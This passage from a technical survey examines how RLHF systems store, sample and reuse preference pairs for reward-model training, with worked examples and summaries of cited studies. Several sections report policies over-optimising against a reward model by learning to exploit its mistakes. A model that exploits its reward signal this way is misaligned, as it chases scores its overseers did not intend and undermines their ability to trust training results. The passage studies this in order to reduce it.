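A system can keep its full history and still draw new pairs more often, for example by reserving part of every batch for the current round. With five batches per round and a fifth of each reserved, each new pair can appear exactly once in the reserved slots. The other four-fifths of the draws come from the whole store. In the 390-round example, expected uses then range from about 27 for a first-round pair to 1.01 for a last-round one, and every label is used at least once. At the end, the drawn pairs are still about 156 rounds old on average.

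Recent systems for replaying rollouts, the scored responses that train the policy, use similar rules. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, keep all the fresh responses in each batch, add replayed ones, and delete any response that passes a maximum age. Their combined method beat both ordinary training and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks with three model sizes. *ReFlow* (2026) instead caps the replayed share of a batch. Rollouts lose relevance quickly as the policy changes, so the right balance of fresh and replayed data could be quite different for preference pairs.

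Recency weighting gives every stored pair some chance of selection but makes newer pairs more likely. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, number the items from oldest to newest and draw item $i$ with probability

$$p(i) \propto 2^{\alpha i/(N_{\max}-1)},$$

where $N_{\max}$ is the capacity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference. They used $\alpha = 10$, so in a full buffer the newest item is 1,024 times as likely to come up as the oldest.

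In a store with room for all 390 rounds, this rule makes a pair twice as likely to be selected as one 39 rounds older. The mean age of sampled pairs at the end falls from 194.5 to about 56 rounds. A pair from round 195 is used 4.9 times on average, up from 3.5, and one from the last round 0.09 times, up from 0.01. First-round pairs are still used about 23 times because the store held few other pairs early on. A last-round pair will probably still go unused, and only reserving a share of the samples for new pairs guarantees its use.

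In simulated robot control, Korniak and colleagues found that recency weighting helped most when the system made few draws per new item. With many draws, even uniform sampling used recent items often enough, and the advantage almost disappeared. The advantage was 1.2% on a standard benchmark with heavy reuse. With batches of 256, their lowest update rate is equivalent to 16 draws per new transition, well above the five in the preference example. This suggests the sampling rule could matter for a preference buffer, although a reward model learns from fixed labels and might respond differently.

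A smooth preference for recent items also worked better than a sharp one. The team compared three rules with the same average recency against uniform sampling from a full buffer of a million transitions. Smooth weighting did best, and a first-in, first-out buffer of about 300,000 transitions also beat uniform sampling. A method that concentrated its draws most heavily on recent data did worse than uniform sampling. The team attributes the difference to variety, since smooth weighting draws from more of the history.

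Age is only a rough guide to relevance. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), another study of replayed responses, tests directly whether stored data still fits the current policy. Older groups of responses failed this test more often, but some of the youngest failed too, and the ages of passing and failing groups overlapped substantially. Stored log-probabilities would allow a similar check on preference pairs.

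### Choosing pairs by loss or uncertainty

Prioritised sampling draws an item more often when the model predicted it badly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced the method for game-playing agents. It measures how bad a prediction was by the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between an agent's estimate of future reward and a later, better-informed estimate. New items enter with the highest priority so that the agent sees each one at least once.

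The natural equivalent for a preference buffer is the Bradley-Terry loss, but sampling by this loss favours mislabelled pairs. Suppose the buffer holds many similar comparisons, judges pick the better response 90% of the time, and the reward model has correctly learned to predict 90%. A pair with the usual label has a loss of 0.11, and a pair with the opposite label has a loss of 2.30. If pairs are drawn in proportion to their loss, each mislabelled pair is drawn 22 times as often as a correctly labelled one, so the 10% of pairs with the wrong label fill 71% of the batch.

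Uniform sampling would keep the reward model at 90%, where the pushes from opposing labels cancel, but prioritised sampling breaks that balance. Let $p$ be the share of judges who choose the better response and $q$ the probability the reward model gives to that choice. Training now settles where

$$p\,(1-q)\,(-\ln q) = (1-p)\,q\,\big(-\ln(1-q)\big).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the solution is $q \approx 0.71$, so the reward model is much less confident than the evidence warrants, even though no label has changed. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves the general result: non-uniform sampling has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with a different loss function, so changing the priorities changes what the model is learning to predict.

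Mislabelled pairs also stay at high priority for longer. An ordinary hard pair drops in the ranking once the reward model learns it, but training on similar pairs with correct labels keeps raising the loss on a mislabelled pair, so it is sampled repeatedly until the network memorises it.

Prioritised replay normally includes a correction that gives frequently drawn items less weight in the gradient, as *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) explains. Applying this correction in full restores the 90% prediction, but also removes most of the extra influence that prioritisation was meant to give difficult pairs.

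A better priority would rank pairs the model can still learn from above pairs that are just noisy. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* proposes ranking items by how much training can still reduce their loss. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) argues that raw error often fails to distinguish missing knowledge from unavoidable randomness, and uses uncertainty estimates instead. With an ensemble reward model, the obvious estimate is disagreement between heads. If all the heads confidently reject a label, its loss is high but their disagreement is low, so the pair gets little priority. Disagreement therefore seems safer than loss for human labels, though this is inferred from how the two measures behave rather than tested.

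Prioritising surprising examples can work well in language-model training. *SuRe* (2025) studied models learning a series of tasks with a buffer of 300 examples. With one replayed example for every two new ones, final accuracy was 74.2% when replayed examples were chosen by surprise and 73.4% when they were chosen at random. With one for every 16, accuracy was 68.4% with surprise and 66.6% with random selection. These examples weren't preference pairs, and the advantage may not hold when labels are as noisy as human choices between responses.

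### Limiting how often a pair appears

Reverb can limit reuse directly by retiring a pair after a set number of draws. If this limit is lower than the replay ratio, the system will eventually run out of pairs and have to wait for labels or train less. This would happen, for example, if it drew five pairs for every new one but allowed only three uses of each.

Shuffling evens out how often pairs are used without setting a fixed limit. In *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, Fujita (2025) puts the buffer's storage slots in random order, samples each slot once in that order, and then shuffles again. In a simulation where items were used about four times on average, ordinary random sampling used some more than ten times and others not at all, while shuffling used none more than six times. In the ten-round preference buffer with $m = 5$, shuffling would use every pair that stays for its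 full term between four and six times.

Shuffling had a modest effect on Atari scores. It gave a higher average in nine of ten games with DQN and in eight of ten with a second algorithm, C51, though many of the individual differences could have been chance. It takes very little work to implement and needs no tuning, so it is a sensible default for a first-in, first-out preference buffer even if the benefit is small.

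Another option is to space out repeated uses. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts and generates new responses each time it reuses one, but only after a cooldown period. According to the paper, shorter cooldowns concentrate reuse on a small set of prompts and raise the risk of overfitting. For stored preference pairs, a cooldown would stop the same pair from appearing in several consecutive batches but wouldn't limit its total uses.

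### The rules compared

The table shows each rule applied to the same idealised run of 390 rounds. Each round adds 128 new pairs and draws five batches of 128. Mean age is the average age of the pairs drawn in the final round.

| Rule | Mean age (rounds) | Spread of expected uses | Pairs stored at the end | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, draw uniformly | 194.5 | 33 for the first round, 0.01 for the last | 49,920 | New pairs have little influence |
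| First-in, first-out, ten rounds | 4.5 | About 5 for most pairs | 1,280 | The reward model forgets earlier kinds of response |
| Reservoir, ten rounds of capacity | 194.5 | About 205 for a first-round survivor, none for 88% of all pairs | 1,280 | Memorising a few pairs and wasting most labels |
| Keep everything, reserve a fifth of each batch for new pairs | 156 | 27 for the first round, 1.01 for the last | 49,920 | Most draws are still old |
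| Keep everything, weight by recency ($\alpha = 10$) | 56 | 23 for the first round, 0.09 for the last | 49,920 | The newest pairs can still go unused |
| Keep everything, prioritise by loss | Depends on the losses | Highest for pairs the model keeps getting wrong | 49,920 | Mislabelled pairs dominate |
| Keep everything, retire pairs after ten uses | Below 194.5 | No pair exceeds 10 | Fewer than 49,920 | Losing early pairs that are still useful |

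## What old preference pairs do to the reward model

A preference label stays true when the policy changes, so responses written by one model can help train another. Anthropic relied on this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It collected almost all of its comparisons on responses from models with 52 billion parameters, then used reward models trained on those comparisons to train policies of seven sizes, the smallest with 13 million parameters. The small policies wrote text quite unlike the stored responses, and some of their training runs became unstable. Policies more than fifty times smaller than the models that wrote the responses still improved.

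Old pairs can still do harm. A reward model that is too simple to fit both old and new responses may learn a rule from the old ones that fails on the new. The judges or their instructions may also change, so that an old label no longer matches what a judge would choose today. Finally, old pairs take up computation even when they add little to training. Once the reward model gives a pair a margin of 4, the pair has about 4% of the gradient weight of an undecided one, but it takes just as long to process.

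### A reward model that sees only length

Correct preference labels can still mislead a reward model. Suppose that quality depends only on length and peaks at 200 tokens, and that the judge always picks the response closer to that length. Early in training the policy's responses are 50 to 150 tokens long, and later they are 300 to 500. The judge therefore correctly picks the longer response in every early pair and the shorter one in every later pair.

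| Pairs in the buffer | Reward linear in length | Reward quadratic in length |
|---|---|---|
| Early only | Longer is better | Must rise from 50 to 150 tokens, and could do anything beyond |
| Later only | Shorter is better | Must fall from 300 to 500 tokens, and could do anything below |
| Both | A compromise that fits only one group | A peak between 150 and 300 tokens, which fits both |

The linear reward has a single slope, so it ranks either all the early pairs correctly or all the later ones. Which group it ranks correctly depends on each group's total effect on the slope. At a slope of zero, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, and its effect on the slope is proportional to the difference in length between its two responses. If lengths are spread evenly over each range, that difference averages 33 tokens in the early pairs and 67 in the later ones. The early pairs therefore need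 to outnumber the later ones two to one to cancel their effect, which leaves the slope at zero and the reward independent of length.

Suppose the policy jumps to long responses after ten rounds of short ones. If the buffer keeps everything and the reward model trains fully on it each time, the slope stays positive for four more rounds and reaches zero in the fifth. Until then, the reward model favors longer responses even though the policy's responses are already too long. With a first-in, first-out buffer that holds ten rounds, the slope turns negative in the fourth round. But after ten rounds of long responses, this buffer contains no short ones, so the reward model no longer trains on any pairs that would keep it from rewarding a five-token response.

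A quadratic reward, $r(\ell) = a\ell + b\ell^2$, can fit both groups, so the early pairs do it no harm. They are also the only evidence that very short responses are bad. If the buffer drops them, each further step on long pairs lowers both $a$ and $b$, which moves the peak towards shorter lengths. Once the peak falls below 150 tokens, the model begins to misrank early pairs it used to rank correctly. This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happens even though the model has enough capacity to represent the true preferences.

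Even when the buffer holds both groups, no stored pair compares an early response with a late one. A reward model whose scores peak at 280 tokens fits every label but wrongly ranks a 400-token response above a 100-token one. Comparing responses from different checkpoints would supply the missing comparisons. Anthropic's interface sometimes showed crowdworkers responses from two different models, and late in the project the team ran several snapshots at once to keep the data varied and to compare the models.

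Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the underlying problem in general terms. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model parameters that best fit pairs from the original policy, and $\theta^*$ those that best fit pairs from the current policy. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}$ for the expected Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's pairs. Then

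$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta^*),$$

and more labels from the original policy don't close the gap. In the toy case $\theta^\circ$ is a positive slope and $\theta^*$ a negative one. The gap disappears if some setting of the parameters reproduces the judge's preferences exactly, since that setting is then best for both policies. Distribution shift therefore does its lasting damage through the limits of the model. With finite data there is also ordinary ignorance, because a flexible model trained only on short responses has to guess about long ones.

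### When the judges or their instructions change

More capacity doesn't help if the annotators' standards have changed. Suppose annotators under one set of guidelines choose the response with emojis 70% of the time, and annotators under revised guidelines choose it 30% of the time. If the buffer holds equal numbers of labels from each group, the reward model will predict 50%, which is wrong for both, because the text of a pair doesn't show which guidelines applied. An engineer would have to delete the old labels, collect new ones for the same responses, or record the guideline version and give it to the model as an input.

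Judges do change in practice. Anthropic's crowdworker pool shifted during the 2022 project, and the team thought label quality probably improved. The team noted that this made it harder to tell whether its online training had worked.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team changed the annotation guidelines as little as possible and credits this with keeping old and new batches from conflicting. They did adjust the guidelines in later versions, after one release used too many emojis. Pairs collected before such a change could pull the reward model back towards the old style.

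### How quickly accuracy falls on newer pairs

The same project made one of the more direct measurements of ageing reward-model data. After each batch of labels, the team trained a new reward model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on everything collected up to that date, and tested each model on every batch. The table shows accuracy on pairs where annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation.

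| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model's accuracy on the next batch of preference pairs was 56% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. After the model trained on that batch, its accuracy on it rose by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy was lower for live conversations between annotators and characters, at 50% to 55% on the next batch and 63% to 67% after training on it.

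Each later model had more data as well as newer data, so the table doesn't isolate age. As a rough check, the September column shows that three further batches raised accuracy on September's pairs by less than two points, which suggests that quantity alone explains little of the jump in accuracy on new batches. Other things changed besides the policy. The product gained image generation, the annotators' questions changed, and some responses came from older models or from prompts that rewrote an existing answer. Test pairs also share characters and annotators with the training pairs from their own batch, which may inflate the model's accuracy.

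The columns also show no sign of forgetting. The December model was at least as accurate on September's pairs as the model trained on September's data alone. But every model was trained on all the old pairs, so the experiment can't show how much dropping them would have hurt accuracy.

Noisy test labels can hide such differences. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge each pair. Training improved the reward model's accuracy by at most about one point when the test used a randomly chosen annotator's label, and by about four points on pairs where all three agreed. Keeping a small test set of agreed labels from each round would help anyone tracking accuracy by sample age.

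### Mixing old and new pairs at Anthropic and Meta

Large developers were already combining old and new comparisons by 2022. Anthropic called its version iterated online RLHF. It used its best current policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the existing data, trained new reward models on the mixture, and then trained new policies. It repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Although the method was called "online", each iteration trained a new model instead of continuing to train the last one.

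The motive was a shortage of good responses in the data. The reward models became less reliable at high scores, which the team put down to having few examples there. By the end, the helpfulness data had three parts:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model;
- 52,000 from rejection sampling, in which a reward model picked the best of several responses, usually 16;
- 22,000 from the policies trained with RLHF.

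The newest kind of response made up less than a fifth of the total.

A controlled experiment tested whether the fresher data helped by itself. The team trained one reward model on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on an even mixture of about 15,000 from each source, so the totals were the same. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture, which is strong evidence against training only on old pairs. The team didn't test whether the newest pairs alone would have done better still. If the crowdworkers improved over the project, that would also have favoured the mixture.

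New pairs, however, are harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all three sources, was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the initial model, 70% on rejection-sampling pairs and 67% on pairs from the RLHF policies. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the same trend in Meta's labels. Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using better models to write the responses as they became available. Over time, annotators rated far more pairs as nearly equal and far fewer as clearly different.

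Labels are probably noisier when two responses are close in quality, and similar responses also produce a small gradient. An older pair may therefore give the reward model a clearer signal about an obvious fault, while a newer pair gives a weaker signal about the distinctions the policy now needs. That is a reason to keep both, though neither company measured the trade-off in these terms.

### Three ways of carrying pairs between rounds

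Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and compared three ways of assembling the reward model's training data. "Take last" uses only the newest pairs. "Concatenate" uses all pairs from all rounds. "Sample" draws equally from every round but keeps the total number of pairs constant.

The experiments took instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection and used small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in the main reward model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model should be much larger than the model that imitates it because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

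Each round then went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs.
2. A new reward model trained for five epochs on the assembled data, always starting from the same base weights.
3. The policy trained for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

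For the comparison of data methods, the policy also went back to its original weights at the start of every round.

| Method | Pairs used in round 4 | Mean sample age | Result in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take last | 1,000 | 0 rounds | Lowest of the three |
| Sample | 1,000, with 250 from each round | 1.5 rounds | Slightly better than take last |
| Concatenate | 4,000 | 1.5 rounds | Best |

The paper plots gold scores against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from the original model's. Beyond about 200 nats, the unit of KL divergence, the gold scores of first-round policies fell below zero. By round 4, scores stayed positive for all three methods. Concatenation's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats, and the ranking of the methods was already visible in round 2.

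Wolf and colleagues attribute the success of concatenation to the size of the dataset. That seems right, since concatenation used four times as many pairs and, with the same number of epochs, four times as many gradient steps. The comparison between sampling and taking the last round is more informative about age, because both used 1,000 pairs. Replacing three-quarters of the fresh pairs with older ones didn't hurt and may have helped, but the difference was small, and the take-last version had only four random seeds while the others had eight.

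Restarting the policy from its original weights each round favoured old pairs. The policy began every round by writing responses like those in the first round's data, and only later wrote responses like those in the newest data. First-round pairs were therefore still relevant at the end, when they were three rounds old. They would probably be less useful in a system that never resets its policy.

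This result is consistent with Anthropic's controlled experiment. For a fixed number of pairs, a mixture of ages clearly beat old pairs alone in one study and slightly beat new pairs alone in the other. The studies differ enormously in scale, and only Anthropic's used human judges.

Keeping everything has a growing cost. With a new reward model each round, concatenation processes 1,000 pairs in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth, a total of 10,000 per epoch compared with 4,000 for the other methods. Wolf and colleagues looked for cheaper substitutes. Making sure that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sampled data brought only a slight gain. They also tried carrying forward old reward models instead of old pairs:

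- **Ensemble:** average the scores of all the reward models so far.
- **Worst case:** use the lowest of those scores.
- **Weight averaging:** average the models' weights to make a single model.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone, and neither matched concatenation. With 160 million parameters, the ensemble and worst-case methods improved the most and came close to concatenation by the fourth round. Larger reward models did better throughout. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cites earlier single-round work in which larger reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation. This fits the toy case, where extra capacity lets the model fit pairs that would otherwise conflict, but a larger model could also help in other ways.

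The team also varied where the policy started each round. Returning to the original weights was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the latest policy did worst. It over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and the weights it had started from led to steady improvement, but couldn't rescue the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Once a policy had learned to exploit the old reward model, fresh labels and a new reward model were not enough to repair it.

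No method fully removed over-optimisation, and gains shrank after the third round. Comparing the full distributions of rewards, rather than their averages, showed that the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

### Reweighting old pairs to match the current policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama propose a way to reduce distribution shift without new labels. They periodically retrain the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to generate, and then continue training the policy with the new reward model.

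A pair contains two responses, so its importance weight is the product of two ratios:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{then}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The full expression also has the probability that the judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ in both the numerator and the denominator. These terms cancel because the judge's choice doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. The weight therefore corrects for how often a pair would occur but doesn't change its label.

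Multiplying each pair's loss by $w$ gives, on average, the loss on the current policy's own pairs. But the variance is high because $w$ multiplies the probability ratios of every token in both responses, so it can be even more extreme than the ratio for one response. In the paper's chatbot experiments, responses are limited to 106 tokens. For two responses of that length, if the current policy gives every token a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the pair's weight is $1.05^{212}$, or about 31,000. If every probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 1/53,000. For two responses of ten tokens each, the same changes give weights of 2.7 and 0.36.

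The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, $W$. One of its two terms also shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so doubling $W$ requires four times as many pairs to keep that term the same.

To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues change the weight in two ways. They compare the current policy with a mixture of the old and current ones, and they raise the result to a small power $\eta$:

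$$w' = \left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\quad \eta = 0.001.$$

The mixture caps the fraction at 10, however large $w$ becomes, and the power then shrinks the remaining differences between weights. With these extreme settings, no pair can have a weight above $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. The two pairs in the example above, whose raw weights differ by a factor of more than a billion, get weights of 1.002 and 0.989. The paper describes $\eta = 0.001$ as roughly a geometric mean over 106 tokens, but that would need a value nearer 0.009.

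The reported gains are nevertheless large. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments and also judged the finished policies against reference responses. The table compares ordinary training, which keeps its first reward model throughout, with a three-stage version that retrains the reward model twice.

| Task and policy | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, three stages |
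|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. In another single run, the team replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and judging, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining added little to the running time, most of which went to generating text for the policy. The three-stage run took 653 minutes, and ordinary training took 549.

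It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains, because the method also changes the penalty that limits how far the policy moves. At each stage, the penalty starts to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed ablation on summarisation, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty and keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

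Win rates showed no clear trend as the strength of the weighting, $\eta$, varied. With two stages and without the mixture, they were 74.3% at $\eta = 0.001$, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. Differences of a few points may be due to chance. Ordinary training scored 64.4% in the same test.

There is no comparison with a reward model retrained on the same pairs with equal weights. Retraining alone might help, because a new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes and the policy has learned to exploit only the old model's mistakes. Anthropic saw something similar when it trained two reward models on separate halves of its data and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores early in training, but later the one it was optimised against gave it higher scores.

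The clearest demonstration of the weights is a small artificial problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text. It used the raw weights and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training improved and then got worse, while weighted training came close to the best possible policy in three stages. Weighting should help most under these conditions, because the weights stay manageable in two dimensions and such a small reward model can't fit the reward across the whole action space at once.

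The paper also tested RLP-SPG, which avoids old responses by sampling new ones from the current policy. It labels them automatically by grouping responses that mean the same thing and preferring one from the largest group. The team's own implementation of RLP-SPG did worse than ordinary training in three of four settings. That supports SEA's rule of keeping synthetic labels out of the preference buffer, although SEA produces its labels differently.

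All the stored pairs in these experiments came from a single policy, and Ackermann and colleagues leave data from several policies to future work. Weighting also can't add responses that the buffer lacks. In the length example, no early response exceeds 150 tokens. Once the policy produces 400-token responses, the weights would favour the longest early responses, and the linear reward would still learn that longer is better.

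## What repeated use of the same pairs does

Reuse affects a reward model even if the policy never changes. Each pass over the same labels makes the reward model more confident in them, and eventually more confident than the judges' agreement justifies. It may also memorise individual pairs. Experiments on other kinds of network suggest that heavy early training can also make a network worse at learning from later data.

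### Why margins keep growing

A judge usually labels each pair once, so no finite margin minimises the pair's loss and every further use pushes the margin up.

Suppose that 70% of judges would prefer the first of two responses. The correct margin is then $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. One judge labels the pair, and training adjusts the margin directly, starting from zero with a step size of 1:

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_k)\big).$$

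| Uses | Margin | Probability given to the stored label | Expected loss on a second judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.857 |

If the judge sided with the majority, two uses bring the margin close to the correct value, and five bring it to nearly double that value. The margin then grows more slowly, but without limit. Once it is large, doubling the number of uses adds about 0.7 to it. A first-round pair in the keep-everything buffer, with its 33 expected uses, would reach a margin of about 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 97%.

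The last column allows for the 30% of cases in which the first judge sided with the minority. Two judges agree on a pair like this 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so the best margin in favour of a single recorded label is 0.32. Using the pair once improves the prediction slightly, but using it twice makes the prediction worse than it was before training.

Step size matters as much as the number of uses. With a step size of 0.2, five uses produce a margin of 0.45, slightly less than one use produces with a step size of 1. A replay ratio that is safe at one step size may therefore cause overfitting at a larger one.

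### How shared weights soften the effect

A real reward model can't set each margin separately, because the same weights produce every score. Suppose judges chose the more detailed answer in seven of ten similar pairs and the shorter one in the other three. If the network gives all ten pairs the same margin in favour of detail, the gradients from the opposing labels cancel when that margin reaches 0.85, and further passes don't change it.

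Margins grow beyond that point only if the network can tell the ten pairs apart. Suppose the margin in favour of detail for pair $i$ is $s + u_i$, where $s$ is shared by all ten pairs and $u_i$ is specific to pair $i$. At the first gradient step, the seven majority labels and three minority labels together push $s$ up by 2 units, while each $u_i$ moves by only 0.5, so the network learns the general pattern first.

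If $s$ reaches 0.85 before the individual parts have moved far, the gradients on $s$ cancel, but each pair's individual part still receives a gradient, with weight 0.3 for a majority pair and 0.7 for a minority pair. Later passes therefore mostly train the network to recognise particular pairs, starting with those whose labels go against the pattern. Some of those labels reflect real exceptions, and others are mistakes.

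This simple model suggests that repeated passes over the same pairs are useful at first but later become harmful. It can't predict how many passes it takes for this to happen in a large network, which depends on how easily the network can tell similar pairs apart.

### Early evidence from InstructGPT

OpenAI ran into the problem while training InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reward models with 6 billion parameters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To collect comparisons faster, they asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

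At first, the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each pair appeared only once, but each response belonged to $K-1$ pairs and could affect up to eight separate gradient steps. The team had already found that the model tended to overfit after one epoch, and repeating responses within an epoch had the same effect.

Their solution was to put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch and average their losses. The reward model then scores each response once and uses that score in every comparison, which also saves computation. Validation accuracy and loss both improved greatly. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), averaging also prevents prompts with more responses from contributing more to the total loss simply because they produce more pairs.

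A pair's reuse count in a preference buffer can therefore understate how often the reward model has seen its text, because the same response can appear in several pairs. A buffer that stores rankings as separate pairs and draws them at random repeats the setup that failed at OpenAI. Drawing all of a prompt's pairs together avoids this problem.

### Iterative data smoothing

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace the overfitting to comparisons that appear too rarely. Their example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once.

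The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap, but the single comparison gives a poor estimate of the gap between the first and third options. It has a 73% chance of favouring the first option, in which case full training drives that gap to plus infinity. In the other 27% of cases the gap goes to minus infinity, and a policy trained on these rewards would choose the third option, which is worth nothing.

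They also prove a general version, which says that for any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which full training makes the expected loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large at least 9% of the time. The 9% figure comes from a rare option that has a $1/n$ chance of appearing in each comparison. This option appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and that one result is misleading 27% of the time, so both happen together about 10% of the time.

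Another result from the same paper helps explain why one epoch works well. If all rewards start equal, a single gradient step over the whole dataset sets each option's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first option would have a net score of about 460 and the third a score of 1 or −1, so the first still gets the highest reward even if it lost their only comparison. The step is still crude, because it gives the second option a much lower reward than the third although they are equally good.

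Iterative data smoothing tries to keep this caution while training for longer. Each stored label becomes a number $y$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the first response is better. It starts at 0 or 1, as the judge decided. After each epoch, the algorithm moves it towards the reward model's own prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\sigma(d),$$

where $d$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. The next epoch trains on the new labels. With a soft label, the push on $d$ is $y - \sigma(d)$, so it weakens as the label and the prediction approach each other.

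Zhu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$ for their neural networks. With that value and the same step size of 1, the margin in the 70% example would be 0.50, 0.61, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.65 after one to five uses. The margin nearly stops growing after the third use, whereas with ordinary training it reaches 1.60 by the fifth. But 0.65 is about twice the ideal margin for a single label. Soft labels stop the margin from growing, but they provide no information about how other judges would have voted.

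The theory covers a narrower case. Zhu and colleagues describe training with two differential equations, one for the gap in reward between two options and one for the label. The equations have only one stationary point, at a gap of 0 and a label of 1/2, so unlimited training would erase even a strongly supported preference. The method works only if training stops after the rewards have fit the data but before the labels have moved much, which requires $\beta$ multiplied by the training time $T$ to be much less than 1.

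Neither condition fits their neural experiments well. If $T$ counts epochs, $\beta T$ is already 0.7 after one epoch. Also, the stationary point is unique only if the recorded votes for a pair are split. When all the votes agree, as they must if a pair is labelled only once, every point where the label equals the prediction is stationary, which is why the example settles at 0.65 instead of returning to zero.

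The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model acted as the judge, with labels sampled from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with soft labels it kept falling until training converged.

The team then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. With the ordinary reward model, the policy began to over-optimise within a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one its true reward kept rising. This suggests that a better reward loss can help the policy, at least at this small scale. The soft labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint after every epoch.

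### Tests on more recent reward models

Later work disagrees about how many epochs are best. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a single epoch worked better than longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen 2.5.

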